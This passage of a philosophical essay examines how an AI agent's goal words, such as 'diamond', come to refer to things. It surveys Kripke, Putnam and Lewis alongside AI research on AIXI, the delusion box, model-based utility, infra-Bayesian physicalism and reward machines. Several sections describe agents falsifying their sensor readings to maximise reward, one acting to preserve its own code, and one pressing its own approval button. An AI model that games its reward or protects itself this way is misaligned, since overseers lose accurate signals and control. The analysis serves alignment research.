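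The definition of "diaglass" mentions what somebody examined, which makes the word seem artificial, but Goodman answered that this depends on which words we start from. Let "glassmond" apply to examined glass beads and unexamined diamonds. Someone who grew up with "diaglass" and "glassmond" would have to define a diamond as an examined diaglass or an unexamined glassmond, so their definition of "diamond" would mention examination. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary. Goodman preferred words people had already used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, instead ranked properties by how well they follow divisions in nature, with "green" above "grue".

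Entrenchment gives a human reader a good reason to prefer "diamond", but it gives a newly built robot a reason only if the robot's design or training carries over the human habit.

### The rule for counting

Saul Kripke raised the same problem for rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defines an operation, "quus", that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. This is correct if she has always meant plus by "+", but if she has always meant quus, she should have answered 5. Her earlier calculations fit both meanings because they all used numbers below 57.

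In a representational scheme, "diaglass" is a problem with binding and "quus" is a problem with the rules of combination. Even when D clearly refers to diamonds, "the number of" can follow an unexpected rule. Computers routinely use such rules. For example, an eight-bit counter holds the numbers from 0 to 255 and returns to 0 when it adds one to 255. A robot that scores histories with such a counter would give 255 diamonds a score of 255 and 256 diamonds a score of 0.

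One reply to Kripke is that we should look at what a person or machine would do, as well as what it has done. The robot's circuit determines that it would give 256 diamonds a score of 0. Kripke objected that what people are disposed to do includes their mistakes. Someone who tends to forget to carry the one when tired has not adopted a different arithmetic. Likewise, the robot could have the goal "as many diamonds as possible" and a faulty counter, or a stranger goal and a counter that works perfectly. The builders' intentions support the first description and the robot's choices support the second, but the circuit is the same in both.

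The reply from dispositions still rules out many interpretations. If the robot's camera responds to diamonds whether or not anyone has examined them before, it will respond to the stones in the left drawer, which counts against "diaglass". But the reply doesn't settle whether an imitation that the camera can't distinguish from a diamond is a D or a mistake.

### When only the structure is left

One way to try to avoid the trouble with words is to write a goal that describes only a pattern, and have the agent look for whatever in the world has that pattern. Bertrand Russell made a similar proposal about knowledge in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), arguing that science tells us the structure of the physical world but not what its relations are in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

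Newman's objection relies on the broad definition of a relation in logic, where any set of ordered pairs counts as one. Given any pattern with n positions and any n things, we can assign each thing to its own position and say that one thing bears R to another when their positions are connected in the pattern. The things then have the required structure. So from the claim that the world contains some relation with a given structure, we learn only that the world contains enough things. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

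The builders define a diamond as a structure in which each carbon atom bonds to four others. If we remove the words and keep the pattern, their goal becomes "Maximise the number of Ps, where P is some property and R some symmetrical relation, and every P bears R to exactly four other Ps." The things in any history with at least five of them can be treated as if they were arranged in a circle. If P applies to all of them, and each bears R to the two nearest things on each side, then every P bears R to four others, and the value of the history is the number of things in it. An agent with this goal would rank a room full of dust above a room with a few diamonds.

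Permutation and Newman's construction both use arbitrary relations, but they affect goals differently. A permutation gives D a definite set of referents in each history, the same size as the original set. The structural goal allows any property and relation with the right pattern, so it no longer distinguishes diamonds from everything else.

Fixing the meaning of even one word rules out some interpretations. If R has to mean chemical bonding, dust arranged in an imaginary circle no longer qualifies. The pattern still doesn't single out diamond, since each atom in a silicon crystal also bonds to four others. The same problem occurs on a small scale in a finite model where two states have identical connections.

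The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which Putnam uses throughout *Models and Reality*, concerns how many things a theory's models contain. In a first-order theory, "every" and "some" range over things, not over sets or properties of things. If such a theory has a model (a structure in which all its sentences are true) and its language has countably many symbols, then it has a countable model. In a stronger form of the theorem, every infinite model of the theory contains a countable one, in which the predicates keep their meanings for the things that remain. In an upward version, a theory with an infinite model has models of every infinite size.

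The theorem leads to Skolem's paradox. Set theory proves that the real numbers are uncountable, yet if set theory is consistent, it has a countable model. A list of all that model's "real numbers" exists, but only outside the model. The sentence "no list contains them all" is true in the model because "list" there covers only the lists that the model contains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* shows how Putnam uses such theorems against the view that the world is as it is whatever anyone thinks. The argument starts with an ideal theory that passes every possible test, is consistent, and correctly states that the world is infinite. Because the theory is consistent, it has a model, and by the upward theorem it has one exactly as large as the world. If we match the objects in that model one-to-one with the things in the world and carry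 the predicates across, the theory becomes true. An ideal theory then seems unable to be false. As Lewis observes, Newman had anticipated this argument apart from some of the mathematics. The theorems supply a model of the right size, and Newman's construction transfers its predicates to the world.

For most goals, Löwenheim–Skolem adds nothing to the permutation argument. "There are exactly five diamonds" can be written as a first-order sentence, which means that there are five different things that are diamonds and nothing else is. In every model of a theory containing that sentence, the word "diamond" applies to exactly five things, whatever the size of the rest of the domain. The theorem matters to an agent that prefers uncountably many diamonds to a countable infinity of them, because no first-order theory can force that distinction.

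A related result is a bigger problem for goals about time. First-order axioms for the step numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on also have models with extra numbers, larger than all of these. If only the axioms fix the meaning of "step", then "eventually there is a diamond" can be true because a diamond appears at an extra step, even though none appears at any ordinary one. A history in which the robot never produces a diamond could then get the highest score. Unlike a permutation, this reading changes how histories are evaluated. But tying "step" to the ticks of a real clock excludes it, because the extra steps aren't moments in the robot's history.

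### "Just more theory"

Putnam argues that a causal theory of reference does not answer the permutation argument. On such a theory, words refer to the things that cause people to use them, so D refers to diamonds because diamonds, and not the cups on the shelf next door, reflected light into the robot's camera. Putnam replies that adding this theory to everything else we believe "is just adding more theory". "Causes" is another word, and an interpretation that permutes the referents of the other words can permute its referents too. If J pairs each diamond with a cup, then under J the cups "cause" the signals from the camera, and the sentence "D refers to whatever causes the signals" is as true under J as under I.

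Putnam gives the same answer to someone who adds sentences about what would happen if things were different. A model that fits every actual observation also includes its own interpretation of "would". He applies the argument to the brain as well, which psychologists at the time often pictured as a computer with an inner language called mentalese. He asks how the predicates of that language come to apply to anything outside the computer if the program for using it refers only to what is inside.

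Lewis replies that Putnam has confused a constraint with a description of it. Suppose C is the constraint that a word must refer to what causes its use. Putnam requires an acceptable interpretation to make the sentences about C true, but the proposal was that the interpretation "must conform to C itself". C is like a speed limiter on a lorry, which works the same way however anyone interprets its manual.

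Lewis also explains why the dispute can seem impossible to settle. Whenever a defender describes a constraint, the challenger can ask what fixes the meaning of the words in the description, then ask the same about the answer. The defender never wins this exchange, but the description may still be correct, with the meaning of its words fixed by the very constraint it describes. Michael Devitt had made a similar point about causal theories in 1983.

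Lewis agrees with Putnam that if causal connections mattered to reference only because speakers had agreed that they should, the agreement would be more theory, because it would be one more thing that speakers say or think. He concludes that what we say and think does not settle what we refer to, or even what would settle it.

Lewis's objection succeeds against the claim that no constraint could fix reference. Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might refer to dogs, and he took this as a reason to reject the view that led to it, that words can have a complete use and still need somebody to supply an interpretation. In his view, "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." He later gave up the argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, which cites his 2015 work.

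A causal constraint excludes the cups interpretation, but that interpretation already gave every history the right value. The constraint is much less effective against "diaglass". Every diamond that reflected light into the camera during training was also a diaglass, so a record of which objects caused the signals fits both words. To exclude "diaglass" on causal grounds, we would need to show that the camera responded to those objects because they were diamonds rather than because they were diaglass.

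## Goals defined on inputs, programs or labelled states

The robot's builders face a choice between "diamond" and "diaglass" because their goal concerns stones in a drawer that nobody has opened. They could avoid the choice by defining the goal on something that stays the same whatever the robot learns, such as the numbers from its sensors, the programs that are running, or a fixed list of labels. A robot that discovers new physics still has the same sensor channels and list.

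### Rewards that arrive as inputs

The best-known goal of this kind belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI has unlimited computing power and no built-in model of its surroundings. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that take its actions as input and print observations. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more, and AIXI drops every program that gets an observation wrong.

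*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an agent whose observations each have two parts, oₜ = (õₜ, rₜ), where rₜ is a reward between 0 and 1 and õₜ is everything else the agent perceives. The agent's utility function is u(h) = r₍|h|₎, where |h| is the length of the interaction history h, so the utility of a history is the reward in its latest observation. The agent picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to its planning horizon.

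The programs AIXI considers can model the world in very different ways, such as by simulating atoms or quantum fields, but they all print observations in the same format, so the reward is in the same place in each program's output. Learning changes how much weight AIXI gives each program without changing what r refers to. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes this as a way to avoid the problem of changing ontologies, because the set of possible input sequences never changes. De Blanc assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and leaves what happens when someone replaces them to later work.

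In AIXI's case, the hardware determines both which slot in the input r refers to and which signal on a wire that slot corresponds to. Nothing connects the signal with diamonds, which is why de Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory. The people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and a reward is only a proxy for that. The reward also comes from a system outside the agent, which the agent may try to manipulate.

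To write diamonds into AIXI's utility function, its builders would need to find the number of diamonds inside each of its programs, but those programs share a format only at their inputs and outputs. Even two clearly structured models of the same room need different formulas for the number of diamonds if one stores the numbers of diamonds and photographs and the other stores their sum and difference. An arbitrary program could predict the camera perfectly while encoding the room in a way nobody would recognise, or while having no part that represents the room. Without a general rule for interpreting such programs, the builders can only specify functions of inputs and outputs.

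### The delusion box

An agent that maximises a reward signal may get the signal in any way it can. To study this, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent's action has two parts, aₜ = (dₜ, aᵉₜ), where aᵉₜ acts on the world and dₜ is a small program that runs in the box. The program converts the observation the world sends, oᵉₜ, into the one the agent receives, oₜ = dₜ(oᵉₜ). At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged.

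The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box after some exploring, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. If it programs the box to show a constant reward of 1, it expects at least P per step. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward in the case where there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

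P > 1/(2 − r̄)

A robot that averages 0.5 by finding diamonds switches once it is more than two-thirds sure of the box. One that averages 0.9 needs to be about 91 per cent sure, but it can become that sure by exploring further.

Other goals defined on inputs have the same problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 when its observations pass a test, programs the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that passes. A prediction-seeking agent makes the box show something easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which values observations that rule out hypotheses, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns too little about the world from signals it produces itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them.

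"Delusion" is a misleading word for what the reward-maximising agent does. The agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation unchanged, so it may still have an exact count of the diamonds in the room. It also interprets its goal correctly, since r refers to the reward signal and the signal is 1. The builders gave the string a stable interpretation, but one about the signal rather than the diamonds.

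### Computing utility from a model

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent should compute utility from what it believes about the world, not directly from what it perceives. For example, he can't see or hear his dogs, so he infers that they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what he sees, but it doesn't change his beliefs about the kitchen because he knows the film is make-believe.

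The formal version has two steps. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history h, weighing how well q predicts h against the program's length:

λ(h) = the q that maximises P(h | q)·ρ(q), with ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|)

It then averages a second utility function over what may be going on inside that program. If z is a history of the program's internal states, and q = λ(h), then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q)·u_q(h, z), summed over every z

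The function u_q can refer to latent variables, since z includes states that the agent never observes.

Hibbard works through two small worlds. In the simpler one, a variable s keeps its value (true or false) for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent sees o, which equals s unless the agent switches on a delusion box and sets o itself. It scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value of s. An agent that keeps observing s can predict it on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it kept the box on permanently, it would lose track of s and average 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

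Suppose we change the goal so that the agent has to guess the next value of o. It can then switch on the box, set o to whatever it guessed, and score 1 every time. The world, the box and the rules of combination are the same in both versions. The versions differ only in the binding, which determines whether the agent has a reason to falsify its own sensor readings.

In the other world, the goal concerns a variable that the agent never sees. The two true-or-false variables it does see run through a seven-step cycle. Two such variables have only four joint values, too few to track seven steps, so the agent infers that there is a third. Its goal is to match the value of "the environment variable that is not observed", a description that fits exactly one variable in the learned model. A 1 per cent chance of a random disturbance at each step gives the agent a reason to keep watching. Hibbard acknowledges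 that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would have no further use for observations.

The model-based approach brings back goals about things outside the agent, along with the problem of interpreting them. The description of the unobserved variable would match nothing if the agent saw every variable, and would be ambiguous if two were hidden from it. Hibbard says that real goals would need richer descriptions, such as text, images and sounds for identifying a particular person. He assumes that the agent has an algorithm for matching these descriptions to its model, so the interpretation of the goal depends on that algorithm. He adds that the match may change as the agent keeps learning, and that a model-based utility function cannot be defined without prior information about the environment.

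The paper also shows that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if it changes its own program only for a strict improvement and its environment can't read or alter that program. But the utility function includes the code that searches for the best model and matches descriptions to parts of it, so all of that code can stay unchanged while "John Smith" comes to match a different part of the agent's model. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that such a function has to take the agent's entire history as its input at every step, because the choice of model depends on all of it.

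Whether the variable u_q refers to corresponds to the intended thing in the world also remains open, since u_q refers only to the model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard uses the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair to argue that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in ways much simpler than self-delusion. This is a fair point about models that predict badly, but it doesn't cover a model that predicts every observation correctly while its variable for diamonds tracks something else.

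### Code that a machine runs

What code means depends on its interpreter, as the Python example showed, but even on one particular machine it also depends on what the inputs represent. For example, the body of a reward function might be the single line `return s[0] - s[1]`, where s is a list of two numbers describing a room. Its builders want diamonds and dislike glass, so they put the number of diamonds first and the number of glass beads second. If another team uses the same file but puts glass first and diamonds second, the function gives higher rewards for more glass and fewer diamonds.

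| Room | Value if s = (diamonds, glass) | Value if s = (glass, diamonds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 diamonds, 2 beads | 3 | −3 |
| 3 diamonds, 3 beads | 0 | 0 |
| 1 diamond, 4 beads | −3 | 3 |

The same code gives every room opposite values for the two teams. No positive affine rescaling turns one column into the other, so the teams have given their machines opposed goals.

The machine fixes part of the interpretation. Its circuits determine what subtraction is, which is part of the rules of combination, and its programming language binds `s[0]` to the first slot of the list. But the machine doesn't fix what that slot measures. If the slots are the variables of the world-model, what they measure is a matter of correspondence and depends on the sensors and routines that fill the list.

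Replacing `s[0]` with `s["diamonds"]` would prevent an accidental swap, but a faulty detector can store the number of glass beads under "diamonds" as easily as in slot 0. The builders could instead include the detector in the goal, so that the program computes the score from the camera's pixels. Nothing outside the program would then need to be interpreted, but the goal would be a function of the camera's input, so the delusion box problem would apply to it.

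### Valuing the programs themselves

A more thorough version of the idea makes programs the objects of value. A goal then specifies which programs should be running, rather than using a program to measure the world. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021) develop a theory that assigns value to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the processes themselves.

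Kosoy and Appel were partly responding to a flaw in how agents like AIXI form beliefs. For an agent that describes the world in terms of its own input, "if every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" is a simple hypothesis, so the agent gives it far too much weight. They object that throwing a towel over a camera should not change the laws of physics. Their agent has no special boundary between itself and its environment, and its own program is one of many that the universe may or may not be running.

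Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents that can't describe the world completely. A hypothesis in it is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action whose worst expected result over that set is best. The physicalist version adds a finite set of programs. A computational universe assigns one output to every program, and Γ is the set of all computational universes. The subset α of Γ contains those consistent with what has physically happened. A program is running if every member of α gives it the same output.

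Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with the product 7 × 9. If 7 × 9 is 63 in every member of α, something physical depends on the answer, perhaps because somebody entered the calculation into a calculator or arranged objects in a 7-by-9 grid. If it is 16 in one member and 42 in another, nothing in the universe depends on what 7 × 9 is.

The bridge transform uses the agent's joint beliefs about physics and computation to infer which programs are running. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program prints 1 and with probability 0.2 if it prints 0, and the agent has no idea which it prints. The two probabilities differ by 0.7, so the transform allows a probability of at most 0.3 that the program isn't running. If the lamp behaved identically in both cases, that limit would rise to 1.

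Under this test, matching a program's steps to grains of dust, as in Newman's construction, isn't enough for the program to be running. The dust would also have to lie differently if the program's output were different. It is less clear whether the test is objective, because any fact about computation that a hypothesis assumes automatically counts as physically recorded. What is running therefore seems to depend on what the agent already believes. Kosoy and Appel suggest that an agent's knowledge is itself a physical fact about the universe that other agents could agree on, and leave the question for later work.

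The agent's preferences take the form of a loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed) on pairs (y, α), where y is the true computational universe and α contains it. Hypotheses may describe physics in terms of atoms, fields or anything else, and the bridge transform converts each one to these pairs. The goal's domain therefore stays the same under any change in physics. Ogren adds that all physicalist agents share this domain, so it makes sense to ask whether two of them have the same goal. By contrast, two agents that value their own inputs and have different cameras define their goals over different sets.

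The theory doesn't specify which programs count as diamonds. According to Kosoy and Appel, anyone building a diamond maximiser must first choose a theory of physics in which to define diamonds. The agent then counts a history as real when the computation that simulates it is running. A chemical definition and a quantum-mechanical one might agree in our universe and differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice as "simply a matter of definition". When a reader asked how the theory identifies the right ontology, Kosoy answered that the theory asserts that computations are the correct one.

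If that assertion holds, the agent would count a sufficiently exact computer simulation of a diamond just as it counts a physical diamond, because the relevant computation would be running. This would not suit somebody who wanted diamonds for cutting tools, but somebody who values minds might welcome it, since Ogren treats a person running on a supercomputer as no less real than one in a brain.

### A restriction on what the agent can dislike

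The 2021 theory also limits which preferences an agent can have. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physical world could always show that it is. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it behaves as if running more programs never increased its loss. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

It drastically changes the goal "diamonds minus glass". Suppose there are only two programs, one simulating a diamond and the other a piece of glass, and their outputs don't matter. The builders write a loss of −1 for the diamond and +1 for the glass. For each set of programs known to be running, the agent uses the worst loss it could face if others were running too.

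| Programs known to be running | Loss as written | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1 |
| diamond only | −1 | 0 |
| glass only | 1 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the loss is 0 if the diamond program is running and 1 if it isn't. The loss no longer penalizes glass, so the agent acts exactly as it would if its goal mentioned only diamonds.

With more serious goals, the principle implies that destroying everything is the worst possible outcome and that creating a separate extra world is never bad, however much suffering it contains. Most people, however, can imagine a world worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest, among other possibilities, that humans are not perfect physicalists or that something in the formalism is wrong. In a later review, Kosoy calls this conflict the strongest objection to the work.

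Ogren removes the restriction with a "conservative" bridge transform. It starts only from the possibilities in which as few programs are running as the agent's beliefs about physics allow, so the agent no longer has to assume that unwelcome programs might be running everywhere. The earlier paper discusses a similar approach but predicts that it would interfere with learning, because finer descriptions of the same world would no longer always agree with coarser ones. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that, under certain extra assumptions, the restriction follows from planning for the worst case, even without the physicalist part. If that is right, a new bridge transform may not remove the restriction for every agent of this type.

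### Labels on states

Designers of ordinary robots more often use a fixed vocabulary. They choose a finite set of propositions, such as d for "the robot is holding a diamond" and t for "the robot is at the tray". A labelling function L then takes each state of the environment to the set of propositions that hold in it:

L : S → 2^AP

Here S is the set of states, AP is the set of propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. A temporal logic formula or a reward machine works on the sequence of labels, not on the states themselves.

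An example reward machine has three internal states: searching, carrying and finished. It moves from searching to carrying when the label contains d. It moves from carrying to finished, and gives a reward of 1, when the label contains t. The formula "eventually, d and later t" describes much the same task.

Suppose the robot picks up a glass bead at step 2 and reaches the tray at step 4. A labelling function that applies d only to diamonds produces the labels ∅, ∅, ∅, {t}, and the reward is 0. A function that applies d to anything transparent and hard produces ∅, {d}, {d}, {d, t}, and the reward is 1. The robot's movements and the machine are the same in both cases.

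The labelling function is therefore the binding, written down separately. It assigns d a set of states, as an interpretation in logic assigns a predicate the set of things it applies to. An environment with ten states and two propositions has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible labelling functions, and the formula gives no reason to choose one over another. The formula and the machine fix only the rules for combining propositions, such as what "eventually" requires.

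Making the binding explicit lets engineers test a labelling function on examples, or correct it without changing the goal. But the vocabulary limits what the goal can express. With only d and t available, a tray holding one diamond and a tray holding twenty can have the same label, and then no formula can rank the second higher.

In a simulation, the programmers can calculate labels directly from the states they created. A robot in a real room cannot observe the true state directly, so a detector has to supply the labels, and detectors make mistakes. How much the mistakes matter depends on the formula. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a diamond on 1 per cent of steps, independently each time. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Over an endless trajectory it is 100 per cent, so the labels almost surely satisfy "eventually d" even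 if the robot never finds a diamond, and the formula no longer distinguishes good behaviour from bad. Requiring three reports in a row reduces the chance of a false success over 100 steps to about one in ten thousand, but over an endless trajectory a false success still occurs almost surely.

Errors that depend on what the robot does are more dangerous than random ones. If photographs always get the label d, a robot that learns this can collect photographs. A detector that works from the camera image makes the whole goal a function of inputs, as with Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent. The labels could instead come from the robot's world-model, but someone would then have to find "holding a diamond" in a learned model, which is the matching Hibbard assumed.

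### Exact patterns of bits

McFadzean exempts exact bit patterns from his argument, as stable but trivial goals. But even "keep 1011 in register 7" depends on conventions about which part of the machine is register 7 and which voltage counts as a 1. Some circuits use a low voltage for 1, and a machine built that way would maintain the opposite physical pattern. The circuits fix these conventions, and learning doesn't change the circuits, so McFadzean is right that the goal is stable. However, the stability comes from the hardware, and an engineer who moves the program to another machine may lose it.

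Whether the goal is trivial depends on what the agent must do to keep the pattern in place. Ring and Orseau describe a survival agent that gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code matches its original code, and 0 otherwise. Code is a string of bits, so this is the kind of goal McFadzean exempts. In one of their environments, trying a certain action erases the agent's code for a single step. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it will not find out if the danger later passes.

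The reward-maximising agent can end up behaving just like the survival agent. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau suppose that the environment can replace the agent's code with a program that always sets the delusion box to show a reward of 0. An optimal agent with its own code intact sets the box to show 1, so it gets the full reward exactly when its code is unaltered. Even if the designers meant the reward to stand for diamonds, the agent now acts only to preserve its code.

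## Referents fixed by the structure of the world

A goal about a reward signal keeps its meaning while an agent learns, but it isn't about diamonds. Some philosophers and alignment researchers think builders can give an agent a goal about diamonds without classifying every stone in advance. In their view, the world's own structure rules out most interpretations of "diamond".

### Values over hidden variables

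In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the problem such a view has to solve. He imagines an AI system that tries to learn a person's values by showing the person pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little attention. The person would rank that world much lower if they knew, but they probably won't notice the genocide from the pictures. If a few pictures do include mass graves, most likely on the news, the system may learn only that the person dislikes seeing mass graves on the news. It would then favour worlds where the killing stays out of sight.

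Wentworth models a person as an agent whose world-model is a causal graph, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. A few of the variables are observations, but most are latent, such as trees, cars and other people. If Z stands for the variables in the graph, the agent has a utility function u(Z) and picks the action a with the highest value of

E[u(Z) | do(a)]

The "do" means that the agent sets the action itself, as when someone pushes a barometer needle down instead of watching it fall.

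The agent acts on an estimate of u, but u depends on the true values of the latent variables. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a drawer holds ten diamonds and a 20 per cent chance that it is empty, so her estimate is eight diamonds. The drawer is empty. A helper could raise her estimate to ten by forging an inventory, or could put ten diamonds in the drawer without telling her. Only the second gives her the diamonds she wants, although it leaves her estimate at eight.

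To choose an action, she only has to know how u changes with the variables the action affects, so she doesn't need to compute u in full. She can therefore value the happiness of people she will never meet or think about.

It is hard to say what the inputs to a person's values are. They can't be complete physical states, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They also can't be the person's own estimates, because she wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to her. The problem is worse for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. He wants more than to believe that they are happy, but if there are no ghosts, the variable in his model that stands for them corresponds to nothing in the world.

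Wentworth therefore asks "what functions of what variables (if any)" in the environment, or in another world-model, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model, and what "correspond" means. In terms of a representational scheme, the question about the environment is about correspondence, and the question about another model is about how to bind the same goal there. A helper needs an answer to at least one of these two questions, because it may predict badly if it uses the person's model, and its own model may not define the variables that her utility depends on.

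He doesn't expect an answer for every variable, but he expects one for "tree". Trees share a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth, and examining one tree probably gives information about others. An alien with a very different world-model could notice this too.

### Properties that are easier to refer to

Putnam argues that almost any theory comes out true under some assignment of referents. His argument depends on treating all collections of things alike, which Lewis rejects. Lewis replies that most collections are miscellaneous, like an object made up of the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A small minority follow objective similarities in nature, and these are more eligible to be what a word refers to. Lewis took the idea of eligibility from the philosopher G. H. Merrill, who treated it as all-or-nothing, and made it a matter of degree. For example, the silver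 things are more eligible than the metal things, which are more eligible than the green things.

Fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge rank highest for Lewis. Other properties rank lower the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to the fundamental ones. The chain for "diamond" is fairly short, since the builders' definition needs only carbon atoms and their bonds, and a carbon atom is one with six protons in its nucleus. "Diaglass", which applies to diamonds the robot examined in training and glass beads it did not, needs definitions of diamond, glass and a robot examining something. If both words fit the training record equally well, "diamond" is the preferred interpretation because its chain is shorter.

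If eligibility alone determined reference, "cat" would refer to something like an electron. Lewis avoids this by saying that the correct interpretation best balances the eligibility of referents with the truth of people's beliefs. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* likewise describes eligibility as a constraint "over and above Fit". It also notes that the simple theory Lewis discusses, on which words refer to whatever makes everyone's total theory true, is a stand-in for his own more sophisticated theory.

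However, what people value may not follow the divisions in nature. A diamond grown in a laboratory has the same crystal structure as a mined one, yet some collectors want only mined stones. If a robot adopts the most eligible referent for "diamond" and has to choose between a hundred laboratory diamonds and three mined ones, it picks the hundred, which such a collector considers worthless. The collector could add "mined" to the goal, but it is less clear what to add to a goal about friendship or a fair trial, since neither has anything like a crystal structure.

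Lewis could reply that what people value only has to be more natural than its rivals that fit equally well, and doesn't have to be a natural kind. As he points out, "grue" is an English word, and people do refer to grue things with it. If the collector consistently refuses to call laboratory stones diamonds, her usage can outweigh the greater eligibility of the crystal. But this reply depends on having evidence of that usage. If every stone in the robot's training came from a mine and nobody mentioned laboratories, both readings fit, and eligibility selects the wrong one.

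Lewis also accepts that the balance between fit and eligibility is vague, which leaves some words with several equally good interpretations. His example comes from W. V. Quine, who asked how we could tell whether an unfamiliar word refers to rabbits, brief stages in the lives of rabbits or parts still attached to rabbits. Lewis thinks the stages and parts are at most a little less eligible than the rabbits. Such ambiguity can reverse the ranking that a goal gives, even though it may be harmless in conversation. Suppose one history has ten rabbits that each live for one year, and another has two rabbits that each live for eight. The first is better by 10 to 2 if the goal is to maximise the number of rabbits, but the second is better by 16 to 10 if the goal is to maximise the number of one-year stages. An interpreter could restore the original ranking by also changing the meaning of "the number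 of", but a robot can't do this if its circuits fix how it counts.

### The cause of the pictures

Causal theories tie a word to the things speakers were dealing with when they acquired it. In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke describes how a name passes from the people who first give it to someone, through a chain of speakers, to people who never met that person. A speaker at the end of the chain can refer to the right person even if most of what he believes about that person is false.

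Putnam made a similar claim about substances in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about what they called "water". Putnam argued that their words still referred to different liquids, because each word applied to any liquid of the same kind as the local samples.

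Suppose two robots start with identical code, and engineers train one on diamonds and the other on cubic zirconia, which the robots' cameras can't distinguish from diamond. They finish training with identical memories. On the causal account, D refers to diamonds for the first robot and to zirconia for the second, so they have different utility functions despite having the same internal valuation. If each robot then enters a room containing both stones, they behave the same way. If both pick up a zirconia, only the robot trained on diamonds has made a mistake. The causal account therefore gives each robot a different standard of success but predicts no difference in their behavior.

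Builders could write this account into a goal: "D refers to whatever caused the diamond pictures in training." They wouldn't have to know any chemistry, and the goal would be about something beyond the camera. But every picture has many causes, including the lamp, the light the stone reflected, the person who put the stone there and the mine it came from. Even if the builders specify the stone, it is a diamond, a crystal and a gem. Philosophers call this the qua problem, because something has to determine whether the sample counts as (*qua*) a diamond or as a gem.

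The causes between the stone and the training record are the most troublesome for a system that learns from labels. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates this with an AI system whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. User1 places objects on the pedestal, and User2 presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. User2 might also add mistakes to the record by pressing the button for a convincing plastic strawberry, or by slipping on a banana peel and pressing it while a scarf is on the pedestal.

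Suppose there are 100 scenes. User2 correctly presses the button for 40 strawberries, and wrongly for three plastic ones and one scarf. She doesn't press it for the other 56 objects, none of which looks like a strawberry.

| What the system takes the label to mean | Labels it explains |
|---|---|
| a strawberry is on the pedestal | 96 |
| User2 thinks a strawberry is on the pedestal | 99 |
| something presses the button | 100 |

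Later causes in the chain from fruit to label explain the labels better, because they reflect everything that happened earlier, including any errors. A system that chose the best-fitting interpretation could then achieve its goal by making plastic strawberries or by building a small robot to press the button. Experiments wouldn't correct the system, because they would confirm that pressing the button produces a positive label.

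One reply is to accept a worse fit in return for a simpler concept. "A strawberry is on the pedestal" explains 96 labels without any model of User2, and the system could treat the other four as noise. Lewis makes the same kind of trade between fit and eligibility. Arbital suggests building in this preference for the simpler concept by forbidding the system to explain the labels through its model of User2. But a capable system might then describe the fruit's properties in so much detail that the description amounted to a hidden model of what fools User2. Limiting the complexity of the strawberry concept might prevent this.

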